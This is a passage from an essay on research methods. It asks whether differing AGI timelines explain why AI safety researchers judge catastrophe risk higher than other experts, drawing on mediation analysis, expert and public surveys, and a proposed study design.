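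A high risk estimate could also shorten a person's timelines. Someone who finds AI frightening has a reason to read about when it will arrive, and much of what they read is by people who expect it soon. Baron and Kenny's regressions would count this influence as part of the effect of timelines on risk, because their method assumes that the outcome (the risk estimate) doesn't cause the mediator (timelines).

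AI safety researchers can have shorter timelines and higher risk estimates than other people simply because of who enters the field. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students already expect AGI soon and think it dangerous. Half of those 100 go into AI safety, compared with 5% of the others. The field then has 95 recruits, and 53% of them hold both views, compared with less than 6% of the students who went elsewhere. If nobody changed their mind, a survey ten years later would still find this difference, even though working in AI safety did not cause it.

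How people came to hold their timelines matters a great deal if we treat insiders' worry as evidence. If they became worried through working on AI, their worry may reflect something they learned there, but if they were already worried when they arrived, it mostly reflects who applies. The distinction doesn't matter if we only want to know how much of today's gap would go away if the two groups had the same timelines.

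Engagement also changes more than one belief. Someone who joins a safety team reads arguments about AI systems that improve themselves, and those arguments give reasons both to expect very capable AI soon and to fear it. Imai and colleagues explain that their result fails when a consequence of engagement, such as this reading, affects both timelines and risk estimates. Measuring how much people have read and adding it to the regression doesn't solve the problem without a further assumption.

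Multiplying average effects can also give the wrong indirect effect. Suppose that working with AI shortens timelines by 0.60 for half the population, who see AI as a tool and don't think earlier arrival makes it more dangerous. For the other half, working with AI doesn't change timelines, but earlier arrival raises the risk by 0.50. The average effects are 0.30 and 0.25, as in the invented survey, and their product is 0.075, but the indirect effect is zero for every person.

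Even the size of the indirect effect can depend on whose view of the danger we use. When Ben took Ana's dates, his estimate rose by 0.6 percentage points, but when Ana took his, hers fell by 3. If Ana is the engaged one, both figures are correct indirect effects as Imai and colleagues define the term. The first leaves a residual of 7.2 points and the second leaves 4.8, so both pairs add up to the gap of 7.8. A regression without a term for the interaction between engagement and timelines gives a single indirect effect and doesn't show this difference.

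In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha conclude that mediation analysis without an experiment is likely to be biased, and that experiments remove only some of the sources of bias. Their warning applies here, since people choose their jobs, reading and friends partly because of what they already believe about AI.

### What 111 experts knew and believed

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to the data we need. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

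Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety concepts were:

- the *alignment problem*, how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
- *scalable oversight*, how to keep control of systems as they become more capable than people;
- *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on;
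- *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

A third of the machine learning experts surveyed had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but the correlation was weak (−0.23, with a 95% interval from about −0.40 to −0.05) and accounted for about 5% of the variation. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

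To see whether timelines explain this, we would need to know when each expert expects AGI, and Field didn't ask. The closest item is the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average ratings for this and two other statements were:

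| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers were the least likely to dismiss AGI as distant and the most worried, as the timelines explanation predicts. Industry staff were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away but slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, which is weak evidence against that explanation. Both differences could easily be chance, since, judging by the averages, there were about 14 industry staff and only seven safety researchers.

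By a rough calculation, views on whether AGI is too far away could explain about 35% of the gap in concern between safety researchers and academics. The two groups differed by 1.70 points on whether the risks are overstated and by 1.32 points on whether AGI is too far away. Field reports that answers to the "too far away" statement were highly correlated with other beliefs. The 35% estimate assumes that answers to the two statements had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, and that the spread of answers was about the same as in the whole sample. With a perfect correlation, the share would be about 70%. Noise in the answers could push the true share higher.

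But responses to the statement are a poor measure of when people expect AGI. The statement covers both when AGI will come and whether it deserves worry, so someone who is alarmed by AGI but expects it in 2060 would disagree, just like someone who expects it next year. Because the statement is partly about concern, its correlation with concern would probably exaggerate the role of timelines.

The survey's question about timing is about when respondents want AGI, not when they expect it. They chose between never building AGI, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon but not as fast as possible, and developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. Their answers correlated strongly with their views on risk. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can simply switch off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8).

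The people with "short timelines" here are the least worried because they think AI is safe enough to build quickly. An expert who expects AGI in 2028 and dreads it would choose "never", and the answer would not show the 2028 forecast. The result is therefore not evidence against the timelines explanation.

Field thinks some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. The influence may also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to learn the vocabulary. A small experiment in the same survey partly tests whether reading the arguments changes people's views. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technology. They included an essay by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's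 *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI.

Views moved slightly towards more concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, though having ratings from before the reading helps somewhat. The experiment therefore rules out a very large change in views after five minutes with an essay, but it doesn't measure the effect of years of reading.

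### Building, publishing and reading

These results are a reason to treat training models, publishing papers and studying safety arguments as separate kinds of technical engagement. People can do them in any combination, and the three may change their risk estimates in different directions.

People who work on AI systems every day see how often those systems fail and how much effort it takes to make them useful. That experience could make AGI seem distant, or make current systems seem easy to control. They also see new capabilities early, which could make AGI seem closer. People who read about safety learn how a much more capable system might go wrong. In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than other respondents.

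A study that adds these activities together could hide large differences between their effects. Suppose that studying safety arguments raises risk estimates by 0.30 in standard units, building systems lowers them by 0.10, and the two activities are unrelated. A combined score would show a modest increase of 0.14. Anyone who saw only that number would conclude that engagement makes people slightly more worried, even though building systems makes them less worried.

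In an older survey of the American public, people with degrees in computer science or engineering expected high-level machine intelligence somewhat later than other people did (GovAI, *High-level machine intelligence*). They were also less concerned about the challenges of governing AI (GovAI 2019). Less worry went with later dates, as the timelines explanation predicts, but technical training went with later dates rather than earlier ones. However, the governance questions covered matters such as privacy and surveillance, and a degree is a weak sign that someone works with advanced AI. The survey also predates today's language models, so the pattern may have changed.

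It is less clear how publishing relates to people's estimates of risk. If writing papers on machine learning raised those estimates by itself, we might expect the academics in Field's survey to have given estimates closer to the safety researchers' than they did.

Studies of the wider public include some of the relevant questions but don't separate the effect of engagement from that of timelines. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed AI experts and American voters in October 2023 about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, and recorded respondents' expertise in AI, but its procedure doesn't include a question about when advanced AI will arrive.

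*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes, who rated their own knowledge of AI and said whether they thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Those who said yes also estimated when. Those who said no gave no date, so the survey lacks timelines for the people whose low concern we want to explain. The question also combines superintelligence with loss of control, so someone who expects controllable superintelligence in 2035 has no way to say so.

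### Changing people's dates at random

If an experimenter changed people's timelines at random, their general outlook couldn't explain the result, because each outlook would be equally common in every group. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment along these lines that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages, in which experts predicted that transformative AI would take people's jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

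Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more supportive of limits on automation or a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three messages, concern about unemployment was higher than in the control group. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 message significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

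This result is only weak evidence against the idea that expecting AI sooner makes people more worried, because the messages barely changed when people expected job losses. If the messages had changed those dates substantially, we could divide the change in worry by the change in dates to estimate the effect of each year. For example, if a message moved the average date five years earlier and raised the average risk estimate by five percentage points, the effect would be one point per year. When the date hardly moves, we are dividing by a number close to zero, so the estimate could be almost anything.

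Timelines may also affect worry about jobs differently from worry about catastrophe. If AI takes a person's job in 2060 rather than next year, they have more time to plan and may already have retired. The danger of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether researchers and governments have time to prepare, which most people answering a survey about their jobs have no reason to consider.

No published experiment seems to have randomly changed people's timelines and then measured their estimates of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after a Harvard event and compared changes among those with different familiarity with the subject. Everyone heard the same discussion, so there was no comparison group, and a discussion of AI risk affects much more than people's timelines.

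Spencer, Zanna and Fong, in *Establishing a causal chain* (2005), argue that psychologists rely too much on mediation analysis and should instead run a series of experiments when they can both measure and manipulate the process. They still see a place for mediation analysis when a process is easy to measure but hard to manipulate. Beliefs about timelines may fit that description, since Menon and Zhang's messages changed them so little. But AI experts might respond to good technical evidence even though a prediction had little effect on the public.

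### A study that would answer the question

The most useful survey would recruit people by what they do, regardless of their views on risk. It would need a few hundred people from each of four groups: technical staff at the leading AI companies, machine-learning academics, safety researchers, and comparable professionals who don't work on AI. A half-hour questionnaire would lose fewer busy engineers than an eight-hour one. The organisers should also pay a random sample of those who don't reply to answer two or three questions, to find out whether they are less worried than those who do.

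If the true residual effect were 0.066, as in the example corrected for noise, detecting it would take a total sample of about 1,800 people, even with perfect measurements.

Each person would answer questions on:

- *Engagement*: hours a week spent building or testing advanced systems, recent publications, and hours spent on safety research, with a short test of concepts in place of self-rated familiarity.
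- *Timelines*: the probability that AGI, under one definition, arrives by 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100.
- *Conditional risk*: the probability of an AI catastrophe within a fixed number of years of AGI, given that AGI arrives in each of those periods.
- *General outlook*: forecasts of dangers unrelated to AI, and of how fast other technologies will advance.

Surveys should ask the timelines questions twice, a few weeks apart and in different formats, so that analysts can estimate reliability and correct for it. Baron and Kenny also recommend using several indicators of the same belief. One could be a forecast of AI's scientific achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave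 it 30%. A question that divides experts this much could help distinguish people who expect fast progress from those who don't.

With each person's p(t) and r(t), analysts could calculate the comparison that Imai and colleagues describe instead of inferring it from other people's answers. They would combine an engineer's conditional risks with a typical outsider's timelines and see how far the total risk falls. Then they would combine the outsider's conditional risks with the engineer's timelines and report both results. Working person by person also avoids the mistake of treating a group's medians as one person's beliefs. The method assumes that people's answers about a hypothetical arrival date are a good guide to what they would think if they came to expect that date.

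An experiment inside the survey could check that assumption. A random half of the respondents would read recent, credible evidence about the pace of AI progress, and a separately chosen random half would read about progress or setbacks in making AI safe. Everyone would then give their dates and risk estimates again. Baron and Kenny describe this kind of design, with one treatment aimed only at the mediator (here, timelines) and one only at the outcome (risk estimates), for finding out which belief affects the other. If shorter timelines raise risk estimates, the first text should change both answers. If worry shortens timelines, the second text should also change both.

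None of this would show whether engagement itself changes people's minds. Researchers could test that using training programmes that have more good applicants than places. If a programme chose by lottery among applicants it rated about equally, those who got in and those who didn't would otherwise be similar. Researchers could ask both groups for their timelines and conditional risks before the lottery, a year later and three years later to see whether the training changes either. The results would apply to people who want such training, and would probably differ between a programme in AI safety and an engineering residency at an AI company.

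Rohrer et al. (2022) caution that a single study can rarely settle how a psychological process works, and this one would leave much open to dispute, including whether a few pages of evidence can shift an expert's timelines at all. But a first version would be easy to run. LEAP's panelists have already given AGI dates and catastrophe forecasts, so a few questions about what they build, publish and read would add the missing measure of technical engagement for several hundred people.
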